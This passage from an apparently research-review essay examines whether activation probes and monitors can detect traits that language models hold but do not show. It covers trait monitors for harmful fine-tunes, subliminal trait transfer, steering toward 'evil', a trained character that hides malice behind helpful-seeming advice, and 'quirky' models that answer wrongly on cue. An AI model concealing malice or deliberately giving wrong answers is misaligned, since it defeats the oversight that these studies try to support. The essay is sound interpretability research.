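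On three held-out training datasets, the monitor missed about four of 217 dangerous snapshots (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Activations can evidently carry information about what a model will do elsewhere, even on prompts where that behavior doesn't show. This is the central assumption of the trained-in test.

Movement along a trait direction didn't reliably mean that the model had acquired the trait. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless math problems moved the seven scores in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Distance wasn't a reliable sign either, since two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The monitor needed all seven scores together, and Nghiem and colleagues had to calibrate it on fine-tuned models whose behavior they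 already knew, so its success doesn't show that the harmlessness direction alone measures harmlessness.

Training data can also carry a trait without any expressive wording. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher model with a trait-inducing prompt wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them. The student's activations moved steadily toward the teacher's direction for the trait, while a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers stayed at a similarity of about 0.1. This method could train an extraverted model on data that contains no gushing, but the teacher's prompt may give it a style as well as a trait, and the student might acquire both. The student would therefore still need to be compared with one trained on numbers from a teacher that only gushes.

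### Which traits are worth training

Training a trait into a model achieves little if the model already has it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) identifies such traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Its 53 traits cover how a model acts as a clinician, a schoolteacher or an agent carrying out tasks, along with 19 general traits that include the Big Five. For each trait, a judge scored the model's answers from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with steering at increasing strengths.

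A trait counted as *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A *steerable* trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. An *intractable* trait also started below 70 but hardly changed with steering, or the model never produced usable examples of it. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one that was intractable. gpt-oss-20b had 29 natural, 18 steerable and five intractable traits, not counting "evil", which needed separate treatment.

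Steerable traits seem best suited to the trained-in test because the original model shows little of them and so has room to change. For a natural trait, one could instead train the model to lose it.

But these labels describe the traits a model displays, so a tendency that it has but doesn't show would get a low score without steering, just like a tendency it lacks. Steerability may also partly measure how visible a trait is in writing. The most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B included hyperbole and impoliteness. Among the teaching traits, playfulness was steerable in both models while patience was natural, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the visible changes in style that playfulness produces.

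The audit treated "evil" separately, and that part comes closest to studying a trained-in trait. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so Zeng and colleagues could not compute a vector by subtracting ordinary answers from evil ones. They instead used a public version of the model fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. Its answers had an average evil score of 56 with the evil prompts and 4 with the opposing prompts, so they could compute a vector from them. When they added this vector to the original model, its average evil score reached 62 in the best setting.

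A direction from the altered model therefore still had an effect in the original one. The effect was uneven. Scores had a standard deviation of 44 on a 100-point scale, so many were near one end or the other. When the model still refused, the refusal appeared in its written reasoning, at the point where it identified what kind of answer it was producing. The experiment doesn't show that the original model contained a hidden evil disposition. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare the vector with random vectors of the same length, and they used gpt-oss-20b itself as the judge. As with other steering results, it remains unclear whether the vector would work as a probe.

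### Choices across opposed personas

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied which of two tasks a character would rather do. Such choices are preferences, not personality traits in the usual sense. They are a more demanding target for a probe because a character's way of speaking may show that the character is sarcastic but not which task it would choose.

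They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks, such as a math problem and a short story, and recorded which one it chose. From these choices they calculated how much the model favored each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict this preference from the activation at the end of a prompt that contained a single task and no persona. On new tasks, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's actual preferences, and at 0.83 when the topic was also new. A probe trained on text embeddings of the same tasks did worse.

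Next, they told the model to act as various personas and applied the same probe. One persona, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty. His preferences correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the probe's predictions for him correlated at +0.24 with his own preferences.

This is better evidence than recognizing Kross's voice would be. The model hasn't written anything yet at the end of the task prompt, so the probe can't be detecting his manner of speech. The tasks are also the same for every persona, so a probe that responded only to their text would rank them identically for Kross and the assistant, whose preferences are partly opposed.

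The correlation of +0.24 doesn't quite prove that the probe's ranking changed. Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe that only predicted the assistant's preferences could do no better than −0.15 on Kross. But the probe matches the assistant's preferences imperfectly, and its errors might happen to match Kross's. Correlations behave like cosines of angles, so Kross's preferences are about 98.4 degrees from the assistant's, and the probe's ranking is 29.9 degrees from the assistant's. A fixed ranking could therefore be as close as 68.5 degrees to Kross's preferences, a correlation of 0.37, which is higher than the observed +0.24.

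A more direct test shows that the probe does not follow a fixed ranking in Gemma. The researchers took 500 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each, wrote the model's answers themselves, and ran the probe at the end of each answer. By default, the probe scored the harmless versions higher by 4.52 on average. With Kross's persona in the prompt, it scored the harmful versions higher by 1.15. A fixed ranking could not have reversed, and the embedding probe continued to favor the harmless versions. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the persona reduced the difference but did not reverse it.

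Wording could still explain some of this, because the personas come from prompts and a probe could respond to a match between words in the prompt and words in the task. Kross's prompt mentions that he likes writing threatening messages and that constructive tasks disgust him, and the mathematician's prompt mentions proofs. In another test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, and the probe ranked the affected task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. The biography's general tone can't explain this result, because the other nine sentences stayed the same. But wording still could, because the changed sentence names the interest, just as a preamble that calls Nadia outgoing names her trait.

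Gilg and colleagues therefore also tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B with characters trained into their weights and no persona prompt. They trained the probe on the ordinary model. For all 11 characters, the probe's predictions matched the character's preferences better than the ordinary model's preferences did. One character had learned to hide malice behind seemingly helpful advice. Its preferences correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. This result is modest, and choosing the best of five layers for each character inflates it somewhat. Still, a persona prompt can't explain it, and a character trained to conceal malice is close to what a hidden-trait test requires.

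A second test of a trained-in trait gave a very different result. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist that chose the harmful task 78% of the time. The default assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well on the persona it was trained on, at 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. They interpret this as a near-null result for traits in the weights. The cause is hard to identify, though, because they measured the sadist with a persona prompt in place, and the successful transfers between prompted personas came from a different model, Gemma.

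The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared" across personas. The full paper claims only that some information transfers, which fits the evidence better.

The sadist is a warning for an extraversion test that training can change how a model encodes something enough to break an old probe. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is more encouraging, since vectors taken from early in training still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B chat model on four traits. But a direction that steers a trait well can be poor at detecting it. If the old probe fails, researchers should train a new one on the fine-tuned models before concluding that the trait isn't there.

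### Knowledge behind a wrong answer

The idea of training a model to have something it doesn't show predates persona vectors. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) applied it to knowledge in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 17 + 25 = 52.

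The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As with the allies in Jayabahu's game, the truth and the model's answer coincide on Alice's prompts. To see which of the two a probe had learned, they calculated

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them, and 75% when it was trained only on easy questions from Alice and tested on hard ones from Bob.

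One dataset separates wording from content. In it, Bob calls a film or product review positive if it contains any of about 2,000 positive words, regardless of its overall meaning. On hard reviews, the best method reached an AUC of about 0.97, recovering 92% of the gap between the floor of 0.69 and the ceiling of 0.99. The probe tracked the review's meaning even though the model's answer followed its vocabulary. A personality probe should similarly detect introversion in the recluse who posts excited reviews of model trains.

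Probes in the middle layers mostly matched the truth, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe performed nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at its best layer. Jayabahu's result shows that such probes can also fail completely. If the layer affects trait probes in the same way, choosing it by steering, as Feng and colleagues did, could make a probe more likely to detect the displayed trait than the hidden one.

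The parallel is limited because a sum's correctness is relevant to the question even when Bob answers wrongly, so it is useful for the model to work it out. Sociability is irrelevant to a question about a tap, so the model has no similar use for it. The quirky models are therefore better evidence that probes can find a hidden trait than that they can find an unexpressed one.

### A trained trait and a natural one

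A narrow fine-tune may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared fine-tuned chat models with their base models. The activation differences included everything that chat training had changed, yet the narrow training was still recognizable. A probe might therefore detect extraversion that researchers have just trained in but miss a weaker tendency from ordinary training.

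The trained trait may also lack much of what usually accompanies the natural one. When Hunter and colleagues trained models to be cooperative, the models became less agreeable, showed less care for the user and complied more with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect. A model trained to choose parties might likewise have learned only to pick whichever option involves more people. Before calling it extraverted, researchers would want to see that it also chooses to talk to strangers, host guests and work in a team, and they should keep those choices out of the training examples.

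Like Cameron's desperation, even a broad disposition may appear in the activations only when something depends on it, such as the answer to an invitation. A probe that distinguishes the trained model from the ordinary one on questions about parties, but not on questions about taps, would still be useful in conversations where other people's company matters.
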